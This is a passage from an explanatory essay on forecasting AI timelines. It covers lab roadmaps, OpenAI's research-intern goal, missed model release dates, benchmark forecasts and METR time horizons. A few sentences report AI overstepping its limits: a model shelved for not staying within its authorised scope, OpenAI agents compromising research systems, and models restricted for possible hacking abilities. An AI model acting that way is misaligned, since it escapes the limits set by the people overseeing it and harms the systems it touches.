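A record of insiders' forecasts about their own fields would help. Researchers could collect every such forecast made before a cutoff, such as the end of 2023, on questions with clear outcomes. People who didn't know the outcomes would sort the forecasts using the five questions. For each forecast, the researchers would divide the actual wait by the predicted wait. If the event hadn't happened yet, they would use the wait so far and record the ratio as "at least" that value. Leaving out all the forecasts of events that hadn't happened yet would make the group look too accurate, and including only those whose predicted dates had passed would make it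 look too optimistic.

Suppose the logarithms of the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 16 independent forecasts, the estimated typical ratio would be within about 13% of the true value two times in three, which is enough to tell a class that overruns by a factor of 1.64 from one that is right on average. In practice researchers would need more forecasts, because one boom or shortage can affect many at once. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against, so the first scores would have to come from narrower questions, such as test results and product releases.

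Armstrong and Sotala's database already had some of the right labels. Grace explains that its columns recorded whether a prediction came from an outside view, a causal model, a philosophical argument or someone's authority. Her correction also shows how easily a labeling mistake can produce a false conclusion about a whole group.

Even good scores wouldn't prove that Amodei was a typical member of his class. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when people make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. If industry-wide developments typically took 1.3 times as long as insiders predicted, both forecasters would have a reason to start from that multiplier. They could still disagree about whether Amodei knew something the other insiders didn't.

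## Lab roadmaps and announced dates

When an AI company gives a date, it may be describing its own work schedule, predicting what the whole field will achieve, or trying to influence whoever is listening. OpenAI (2025) did all three in its livestream of 28 October 2025. Pachocki described an engineering plan to have AI research interns by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He also made a forecast about the field, saying that superintelligence, meaning systems smarter than all of us in many critical respects, was possibly less than a decade away. OpenAI also had a reason to influence its listeners, since Altman said it had committed about $1.4 trillion to data centres over many years, which it would have to raise or earn.

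Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, reported that OpenAI finished its conversion to a public benefit corporation on the same day it announced these dates. The conversion gave OpenAI new ways to raise capital, so investors had reason to pay attention. An early date can also attract staff or worry rivals. These incentives don't show that the dates were insincere, and Altman warned viewers that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably".

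The planning fallacy applies only to dates based on an engineering plan. Dates based on a forecast about the field have the errors of the forecasting method. If a company picks a date for its effect on listeners, the error is what Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation, and its size depends on what the company hopes to gain.

OpenAI's plan also rested partly on a trend. Pachocki said that current models could do tasks that take people about five hours, that he expected this length to keep growing, and that the company was planning for that growth. If an intern's longest tasks take three working days, or 24 hours, the length had to double about 2.3 times in 11 months, or once every 4.9 months. METR later estimated the doubling time at 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 6.4 months for those released since 2019. So a forecaster who knew nothing of OpenAI's plans might have chosen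 roughly the same date for the intern.

### Dartmouth and the Fifth Generation

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer study at Dartmouth College. Their proposal reads more like a project plan, though people often treat it as a prophecy. It called for ten people to work for two months in the summer of 1956 on a budget of $13,500. They would try to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. The organisers expected "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems.

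The foundation provided a little over half the money. McCarthy later said that participants came at different times and mostly pursued their own research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a program that proved theorems in logic, but they had started it before the meeting.

Whether the 1956 Dartmouth summer project overran depends on what it was supposed to deliver. If the theorem prover counts as a significant advance, the organisers met their schedule. If the project was supposed to produce a machine that uses language, and ChatGPT in 2022 was the first good enough to count, then two months became 66 years, an overrun factor of about 400. A forecaster could defend either interpretation, so the project is of little use for calculating a typical overrun.

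Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set a more detailed schedule for its Fifth Generation Computer project, which began in 1982. The ministry planned ten years of work, in stages of three, four and three years. The planners wanted computers that could reason from large stores of knowledge, hold conversations and translate between languages. Their speed target was 100 million to one billion logical inferences a second.

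The ministry added a year to the final stage, so the overrun factor was 1.1. The researchers built parallel computers that reached the lower end of the speed target, but they did not build the planned machines that could converse. Companies had little use for the specialised hardware because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap by then. Judged only by its dates, the project was nearly on time, but like the Sydney Opera House, it delivered less than planned.

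### What counts as an intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first of its two goals. It defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hadn't given this definition on the livestream, and its leaders described the intern in several ways over the following year.

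| Date | Description of the intern |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | A system that uses a lot of computing power to speed up OpenAI's researchers meaningfully |
| March 2026 | A system to which researchers can delegate tasks that would take a person a few days |
| April 2026 | A system that works mostly by itself, but for a shorter time or on more specific tasks than the full researcher |
| September 2026 | A system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them a few days long |

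The March description is from MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), and the April one is from the Unsupervised Learning podcast interview *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Altman had also wanted the system to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI's September announcement did not include a number of GPUs.

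The original purpose was to speed up research, and most of the evidence OpenAI published was about how much its staff used AI. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Across the research staff, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. OpenAI cautioned that research as a whole probably wouldn't speed up by as much as these figures.

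Over the previous six months, people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the intern's successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition, and in April Pachocki had described a system that works mostly by itself.

In OpenAI's favour, the company didn't invent the standard of tasks lasting a few days to fit its results, since Pachocki had mentioned tasks of that length six months before the deadline. It also published the figure on interventions itself. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) acknowledged that human interns need supervision too, but objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

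People could easily interpret the word "intern" differently. *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (Cawley, 2026) described the system's work as "menial tasks", although OpenAI's definition included tasks that would take a skilled researcher days.

### How a team can keep its date

The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so a system counts as able to carry out three-day tasks whether it completes one in ten or nine in ten. OpenAI estimated success rates with an AI classifier that judged the outcome of each task, and it excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

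In a November 2026 update, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help in March and 35% in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported the company's warning that some of the gain might have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated.

Suppose OpenAI had promised in October 2025 that an intern would complete half of these tasks unaided. If success keeps rising as it did from March to October, the agents will reach that level in early 2027, four to six months late. Since the plan was for 11 months, the overrun factor would be about 1.4 to 1.5, a little below the thesis students' 1.64. By OpenAI's own definition, the overrun factor is no more than 1.

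A team can benefit from a loose definition without cheating. If it looks at what it has built and then describes the goal in those terms, it may not notice that it chose a definition. Suppose it could reasonably choose any of four definitions and has a 40% chance of satisfying each by the deadline. If the chances are independent, it has an 87% chance of satisfying at least one. In practice the definitions would overlap, so the advantage would be smaller.

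Buehler's thesis students couldn't decide for themselves whether they had finished, because the course coordinator recorded when they submitted. A comparable test for an AI company would need a set of tasks, a success rate and an outside examiner, all chosen before anyone knew the results. OpenAI has argued that governments should require AI companies to track and publish their progress towards automating their own research. Publication would help outsiders follow that progress, but a company would still have an advantage if it chose how to measure it.

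### Model releases

Model release dates are easier to check, because the public can see whether a model is available. The table compares nine announced or reported dates with what happened. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, gave most of these dates in posts on X. The Wall Street Journal reported Meta's internal target for Behemoth. GPT-oss is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download.

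| Model | Planned date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | End of 2024 | 17 February 2025, seven weeks late |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Within weeks of 12 February 2025 | 27 February 2025, on time |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | A couple of weeks after 4 April 2025 | 16 April 2025, on time |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | April 2025 | Still unreleased when Meta launched a new model family in April 2026 |
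| Grok 3.5 (xAI) | Early May 2025 | Never appeared under that name |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | June 2025 | 5 August 2025, five weeks late |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Just after 4 July 2025 | 9 July 2025, on time |
| Grok 5 (xAI) | End of 2025 | xAI was still releasing versions of Grok 4 in August 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | October 2026 | OpenAI shelved it in September |

For six of the nine dates, the model didn't appear on time or the company gave up before then. Even if the nine were a random sample, the true share of missed dates could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%, so these dates can't establish how often AI companies are late. They aren't a random sample, because missed dates get more attention than met ones and four of the nine are from one company whose chief executive is known for ambitious deadlines.

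The sample suggests that labs are more likely to meet dates they announce closer to release. OpenAI and xAI announced the three punctual releases about two weeks ahead, when the models were presumably close to finished. Musk gave the date for Grok 3, which came out late, about six months ahead. Schedule overruns on Hong Kong road projects similarly shrank as the projects became better defined. But Musk gave the date for Grok 3.5 only about a week ahead and missed it.

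Companies' announced dates can slip even for simpler products. On the October 2025 livestream, Altman said that an adult mode for ChatGPT would arrive in December. That December, OpenAI postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026.

Name changes also make it hard to count hits and misses. In June 2025 Musk suggested that Grok 3.5 might be called Grok 4. If it was the same model, the table includes one project twice, as a miss under one announcement and a success under the other. Average lateness would also be misleading, because it would leave out every model that was never released, as the students' averages left out unfinished theses.

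In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. As far as the public knows, the engineers had built the model in time, but the company decided it wasn't safe to release. Most records of overruns don't cover delays for this reason. OpenAI had also postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, though only by weeks.

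Infobae reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. If GPT-6.2 is the same project as GPT-6.1 with its faults corrected, the release was less than three weeks late. If it is a different model, GPT-6.1 was cancelled and has no overrun factor. Neither case means that AI capability fell behind a trend, because OpenAI had already built the withheld model.

### The automated researcher

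OpenAI's second goal is further away and harder. In April, Pachocki said the full researcher would differ from the intern in how long it could work mostly by itself and how specific its instructions had to be. He didn't expect to be able to tell a system to "go solve alignment" in 2026, but for more specific ideas, he thought OpenAI had the pieces and mostly needed to put them together. Planners who take the inside view usually talk this way, and putting the pieces together can take longer than planned.

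OpenAI's November figures suggest what the intern still lacks. Infobae reported that researchers on the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2, some first-stage researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all their central ideas. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents also struggled to plan experiments and use research judgement. A longer time horizon may not fix this if the difficult part is deciding which experiment to run.

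The planned wait for the researcher was 29 months. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 1.5, the factors from the stricter test of the intern, gives a date between about March and June 2029. Those factors come from one made-up test of one earlier goal, so the result only illustrates how far an ordinary overrun would move the date.

A forecaster can also watch whether the date moves. Suppose a planner always underestimates the remaining work by the same factor, *f*, and updates her estimate honestly. With *R* months of work really left, she says it will take *R*/*f*. A year later the true figure has fallen by 12 months, but her estimate has fallen by only 12/*f*. Her finish date has therefore moved later by

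12 × (1 − 1/*f*) months

If *f* is 1.64, the date slips 4.7 months a year. OpenAI gave March 2028 as its goal in October 2025 and again in September 2026. A planner with that bias would have delayed the date by about four months in that time. The unchanged date is mild evidence that OpenAI's schedule is better than the students' were, but the company may also have kept it for appearance's sake and planned to revise it later.

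OpenAI's description of the goal has changed, though. On the livestream, Pachocki described a "fully automated AI researcher" and systems that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. In September, OpenAI wrote that it aimed to build a researcher that could work under human supervision. The change may be a safety decision rather than a sign of a less ambitious goal, since a capable system can still have a supervisor. But it would be easier to claim success for a supervised system, so whether OpenAI is judged to have met its goal in March 2028 could depend on which description is used.

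Safety problems could also delay the work. OpenAI has admitted that it doesn't yet know how to fully automate AI research safely (Fortune, 2026). In July 2026, after its agents had compromised research systems, the company shut down part of its training infrastructure and then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted the Astra models further because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers offset about 85% of the loss by moving to other models.

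A pause on one model may delay a research programme much less than it delays that model. OpenAI has said it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough, and schedule records for roads and theses provide no basis for estimating how likely that is.

### Leaders' dates for AGI

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science and technology office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines that could use a computer as a person does and work on their own for days or weeks.

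Like Amodei's forecast two months earlier, this date mixes a plan with a prediction about the field. In the same document, Anthropic asked the government to tighten controls on chip exports and provide 50 more gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. Those requests would seem less urgent if powerful AI were decades away.

The membership test for reference classes doesn't settle how to treat such a date as a whole, but a forecaster can treat the parts of the description separately. There are measurements of how long AI can work by itself, so a trend is a reasonable guide to that part. Nobody has measured progress over time toward matching Nobel winners across most disciplines, and someone has to judge when a system has done it.

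When a livestream viewer asked when AGI would happen, Pachocki said people would probably look back on these years as a transition rather than a single moment. Altman thought the term had become so overloaded that it was more useful to name a goal, such as the automated researcher, and define it. A defined goal is easier to check, but OpenAI had not yet published a test for the automated researcher.

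Leaders with similar incentives can give different dates. In April 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI was five to ten years away, much later than Anthropic's forecast. Raising money can't fully explain early dates, since Google also benefits when investors are excited about AI.

Repeated forecasts by the same person are more informative than a single date. In March 2024 Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In January 2026 he said it might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. His date moved by one to two years in 22 months. Applied in reverse, the formula gives an *f* of about 2.2 for a one-year slip. A two-year slip means the date is receding faster than time passes, which no multiplier can correct. Two remarks are thin evidence, and Musk may have meant slightly different things by them, but the calculation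 doesn't depend on whether he was planning, forecasting or promoting his company.

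## Benchmark thresholds and deployment milestones

Musk named no test in his forecasts, so nobody can say exactly when AI will have become smarter than any human in his sense. A *benchmark threshold* avoids this problem by posing a question that resolves when an AI system reaches a stated score on a stated test, such as 85% on SWE-bench, in which models fix real faults in published software. A *deployment milestone* resolves when AI use reaches a stated level, such as one in ten American firms. Forecasters like both kinds of question because they can check the answers long before AGI arrives.

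### Why thresholds belong with trends

Forecasting when AI will reach a benchmark threshold resembles forecasting a capability trend. Any developer's system can reach the score, the people who pose the question usually aren't building the systems, and forecasters can extrapolate from past scores.

Extending a benchmark score takes care, because it can't pass 100%. The best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose from about 44% in 2020 to 86% in early 2023, or about 14 points a year. At that rate it would have passed 100% about a year later. It is better to extend the logarithm of the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. For a score *s*, this is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which rose from −0.24 to 1.82 over the same period, or about 0.69 a year. At that rate the score would reach 90% about seven months later and would never reach 100%.

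Many benchmarks are too new to have a trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out in 2025 that each benchmark measures something different, so forecasters can't join them into one series. A forecaster with a chart of speech recognition scores in 2013 could have made a fair guess for 2015, but couldn't have used it to predict that reading comprehension would improve quickly after 2016. Nor could anyone forecast scores on the tests that would challenge the AI systems of 2027, because those tests didn't exist yet. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A forecaster may therefore have only one or two scores when a forecasting question opens, and has to estimate the slope by judgment.

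Scores can also improve faster than the skill that people want to forecast. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an essay on METR's chart, calls this *benchmark bias*. Tests with precise, automatically checkable answers are easy to build, and companies can train models on the same kind of answers, so AI systems tend to be unusually good at whatever people can easily test. This is a reason to expect a benchmark score early, and to expect AI to do the work that the test represents later than that.

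### How forecasters have done

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, set up a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores that AI would reach by June 2022. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 13%, but the best model reached 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best model reached 68%. If the odds of a correct answer on MATH had kept rising at the pace the forecasters expected, reaching 50% would have taken more than three years instead of less than one.

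The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger tournament in 2022 with specialists and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record on other kinds of questions. The specialists gave a 9% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in July 2025. On MATH, the specialists had given a 21% chance to the score that models reached by mid-2025, and the superforecasters had given 9%. The superforecasters did worse even though they were the most practised at taking the outside view, which is uncomfortable for its advocates. Perhaps the superforecasters relied on the general rule that things change slowly, which is a loose reference class when a measured series is available.

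Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the same kind of mistake while working from the data series itself. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she had published that January. She had predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The best model at the time could do tasks of about five hours, and she was using a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. In her footnotes, she calculates the forecasts that other readings of the same chart would have given.

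| Pace of growth, starting from five hours | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 212 days, as since 2019 | 16 hours |
| Two doublings a year, her rule of thumb | 20 hours |
| Doubling every 118 days, as since 2024 | 43 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months, as in 2025 alone | 54 hours |

Within weeks METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take the number literally, since the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them on all six attempts. She decided she should have based her forecast on the previous year's pace instead of the previous seven years', and raised her guess for December to over 100 hours.

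Cotra may have raised her forecast too far, which is easy to do after an earlier forecast proves too low. Faisal's report in November put the best models at about 40 hours, which was the top of Cotra's January range and well under half of her new figure. METR had changed its tasks again by then, so the comparison is loose.

Others underestimated too. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, which attacked people in 2025 for extrapolating METR's trend, gained a note in 2026 in which the writer said he seemed to have been wrong. In November METR published a study of Anthropic's research, based on 11 weeks of access to the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. According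 to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR attached strong caveats to that finding. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists the main ones: the index covers easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much on trust.

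Some forecasts of test results have instead overestimated progress. The best-known cases come from *AI 2027*, and readers discussed them in August 2025 in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The scenario predicted a top SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of that month. The actual top score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out in April, so models had made about half of the expected gain. The scenario's fastest curve also predicted an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. METR had just measured 25 minutes for GPT-5, which one reader called strong evidence against the curve.

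The reader was right about 2025. But by Naam's reading of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reached a four-hour time horizon at 80% success early in 2026, about a year after *AI 2027* came out. The fastest curve in *AI 2027* had predicted it would take nine months, so even this aggressive forecast missed by much less than the thesis students did.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on test scores. Multiplying their predicted waits by an overrun factor would have made nearly all the forecasts in this record less accurate, except those in *AI 2027*. The record is biased, because people tend to write up forecasts that turned out badly wrong, and because most of these questions covered the same few years of fast progress in maths and programming.

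### How wording moves a question

Small differences in a threshold question can take it out of the trend class. If five labs each have an independent 40% chance of passing a test by a given date, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes. If the question instead requires a single system to pass four such tests, and results on the tests are also independent, each lab has a 2.6% chance of passing all four, and the chance that any lab does so falls to 12%. Real labs and tests are far from independent, so the true drop would be smaller.

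The forecasting site Metaculus has a popular question on when "weakly general AI" will arrive. A single system must pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, answer at least 90% of a set of tricky questions about what pronouns refer to, score well on the maths part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and explore the whole first level of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after limited practice. Early in 2024, the forecasters' median date was in 2026. By July 2026 it was August 2028, although models had improved on almost every test in the meantime.

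A median forecast that recedes while scores rise resembles the schedule of a late project, except that nobody is running this project. AI companies gain little from entering a chatbot in an old contest or training it on a 1980s video game, and somebody has to do both with the same system before the question can resolve. A forecaster therefore has to estimate when someone will bother, and test scores don't help with that estimate. Over a longer period, the site's dates have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that its forecasts for both weak and strong AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, even though the strong version also requires skill with robots.

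The wording of time horizons is also ambiguous, especially for longer tasks. Cotra gives the example of a maths test with 10,000 easy questions for primary school children. It would take one person about 83 hours, but an AI that finished it would have shown only that it could do a thirty-second task many times. Counting the horses in *Anna Karenina* might take one reader ten hours, but a team of 300 might do it in a minute. METR avoids such tasks by choosing ones that are hard to split up, but few month-long tasks are. Most software projects of that size break down into smaller jobs that people can do in parallel, and Cotra suspects that an AI able to do 80-hour tasks reliably could make progress on projects of almost any length. The answer to when AI will reach "a one-month horizon" therefore depends on which month-long tasks are chosen.

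Survey forecasts move even more. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for a capability, which tests can track, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also depends on employers. Sarma and colleagues report that the capability date had moved 13 years earlier since the previous survey, from 2060, while the automation date had moved 48 years earlier, from 2164. No real-world trend shifted by half a century in the year between the surveys. Even when the definition stays the same, changing how the question is framed can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

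### Launches and adoption

Deployment questions similarly divide into projects and trends. A company's plan to launch a product by a given date is a project, so the history of late projects applies. The number of people or firms using that kind of product is a trend, to which any company can contribute.

Self-driving cars illustrate both project schedules and capability trends. In April 2019, Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first paid service in June 2025, in one city, with a few cars and an employee in each. Even the launch, which was due within 20 months, took 74, an overrun factor of at least 3.7. Robotaxi adoption followed a different path because Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, supplied it. Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every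 five months. A forecaster who applied Tesla's delay to all robotaxis would have missed this growth. But extending Waymo's 2025 curve to the whole country would have meant assuming that the company would keep adding cities, regulatory approvals and cars at the same pace.

These questions can take a long time to settle. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, mentions a bet on autonomous vehicles that he made with a friend in 2010 and that came due in March 2026.

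OpenAI's target for ChatGPT's user numbers nearly matched the trend. The company reportedly hoped to have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The count had doubled from 400 million in February to 800 million in early October, and at that pace it would have passed a billion in late December. Instead, OpenAI announced 900 million in February 2026. It missed the target because growth slowed, not because it failed to build something. Growth must slow when a product already reaches a large share of the people who are online, so a forecast needs a curve with a ceiling to avoid this error.

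Plans can also turn out too low. The Information reported in February 2025 that Anthropic's base case for the year was $2.2 billion in revenue. By August, its annualized revenue exceeded $5 billion. Doubling every estimate of how long things take would have made this forecast worse, because it depended on how fast customers would come rather than on the planners' own work. Some people then extrapolated the growth. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus mocks a projection that Anthropic will have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030 as a "trillion pound baby fallacy", since a baby that doubles its weight in four months doesn't keep doing so until college.

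AI adoption across the economy has grown more slowly than test scores. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, doubling about every 16 months. METR's time horizons were doubling every four to seven months over the same period. If the odds of adoption keep growing at the same rate, the method used above for test scores, 50% of firms will be using AI around the end of 2029. This extrapolation uses only two data points, and the bureau has since widened its question to cover AI in any business function, which raised the reported share. The survey also counts a firm with one chatbot subscription the same as a firm that has automated its accounts department.

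Firms may use AI for less than its test results suggest because of the systems' own limits, not only because managers are slow to adopt it. In 2025, Epoch AI asked why people were still writing their own emails, which rarely take an hour, if AI could do hour-long tasks. The essay attributes this partly to people underusing the systems, but more to limited reliability and to time horizons that vary enormously between kinds of work. A job that requires ten tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per task, it would succeed about one time in nine, and someone would still have to check the results to find the successful attempt.

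### Benchmark horizons and work inside the labs

A more direct comparison became possible in 2026, when OpenAI and Google both reported how often their AI agents succeed on real research tasks of different lengths. In November, Naam compared those figures with the horizons that forecasters had been using in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He found that, at an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own data imply because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for tool failures.

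Naam compared these with an estimate built from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index, so the index score can be used to roughly estimate the horizon of a model METR hasn't tested. These estimates were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, while the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. He also argued that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart implied.

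On an exponential trend, multiples like these are less decisive than they sound. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which at four months each is a delay of 20 months. Naam concedes that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap. His case depends on whether real work is improving as fast as the benchmarks.

OpenAI published success rates for two lengths of task, in March and in October, which is enough for a rough check. Putting each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's success curve through the two points gives these horizons:

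| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, within the range of METR's estimates. At 80%, it grew by less than a third in seven months. So the data support Naam's view if 80% is the right standard, and fit the forecasters' chart reasonably well if 50% is. The 80% figures are much less certain, because neither group of tasks had a success rate near 80%. If October's figure for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. Still, if agents are becoming able to do longer tasks some of the time much faster than they are becoming reliable at them, that would explain why researchers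 use them so much but supervise them so closely.

The two sides of Naam's comparison measure task length differently, since METR timed newcomers to the code rather than a company's own experts. Naam accepts that this could make benchmark horizons up to ten times too long, and says that *AI 2027* itself warned about this. Dividing the horizons by ten leaves gaps of 3.3 and 4.1 times, which is about two doublings, or eight months.

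The benchmark side of the comparison is also an estimate. METR didn't measure the horizons that Naam found to be 33 and 41 times too long. They are roughly nine hours and six hours, compared with the four hours at 80% success that he reads off METR's chart for Mythos Preview, and they depend on the five-point rule still holding for newer models. If it doesn't hold, the error comes from the rule, which METR didn't propose.

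The success rates companies report for their own agents depend on which jobs researchers choose to hand over. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks writing code for running models. A team that gave its agents 30% monitoring and 70% coding would see a 41% success rate. If it shifted to 60% monitoring, the rate would rise to 57% with no change in the agents. Success rates can also understate improvement if researchers trust better agents with harder work. TechRadar lists a similar spread by type of work, from 69% on communication to 43% on building research infrastructure. Google has published figures for only one period, so they don't show a trend.

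Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had answered the general objection before Naam's post. He argued that messy work should follow the same path with a delay, since METR had found that AI improved at a similar rate on messier tasks. This is a good reply to anyone who points only to the size of the gap. It is weaker for research, which Todd acknowledges is messier than any of METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists the differences METR had itself noted between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score METR's tasks, no other agents are involved, and few of the tasks require using a limited resource sparingly or penalize mistakes.

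METR's November update gives Naam some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an account of it from MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially on a set of tasks that now included much longer and more open-ended ones. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer than debugging to choosing a research project. Progress on tasks with checkable answers is fast, but there is little evidence that it carries over to judgement. That matters more for OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher than for a question about a coding score.

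### The missing trend for remote work

Settling the dispute over horizons inside AI companies would only tell us about programming and AI research, which employ a small share of the people who work at a computer. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ege Erdil asked which trend to extend to find out when AI will be able to do all remote work. No benchmark measures that. The share of American income that goes to workers is relevant, but it has changed so little that extending it would put full automation a century or more away. Erdil suspects that people who give short timelines are extrapolating from their sense of how impressive AI is, and nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can replace a remote worker.

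He used revenue instead. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and jobs that people can do from home account for about 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. He scaled that up to the whole world, adjusting for poorer countries having fewer such jobs, and got about $20 trillion. He reasoned that if AI did all of that work, spending on AI should be roughly that much. He chose NVIDIA's revenue as the best available series because the company makes most AI chips, sells to the whole industry and publishes accounts every quarter.

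Reaching $20 trillion would take about seven doublings of NVIDIA's early-2025 revenue. The time required varies very widely depending on how the growth rate changes. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes a year.

| What happens to the growth rate | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 7 years |
| Falls by 30% with each doubling | 26 years |
| Halves with each doubling, which is growth in a straight line | 127 years |

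Erdil's own extrapolation with no slowdown gave seven to eight years. NVIDIA's revenue had been growing linearly since early 2023, and on his figures continued linear growth would take a couple of centuries. He thought that was clearly too pessimistic and preferred the middle case. His median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, down from the 40 he gave in 2023, with around a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

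Erdil justified the slowdown with a past case. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After the dotcom boom ended, growth slowed about tenfold, and revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000, adjusted for inflation. This is an outside view built from a single case, chosen because it resembles AI. Someone who chose solar panels would get a different answer, though Erdil could fairly reply that solar companies, unlike AI companies, were not trying to capture a third of the world's wages.

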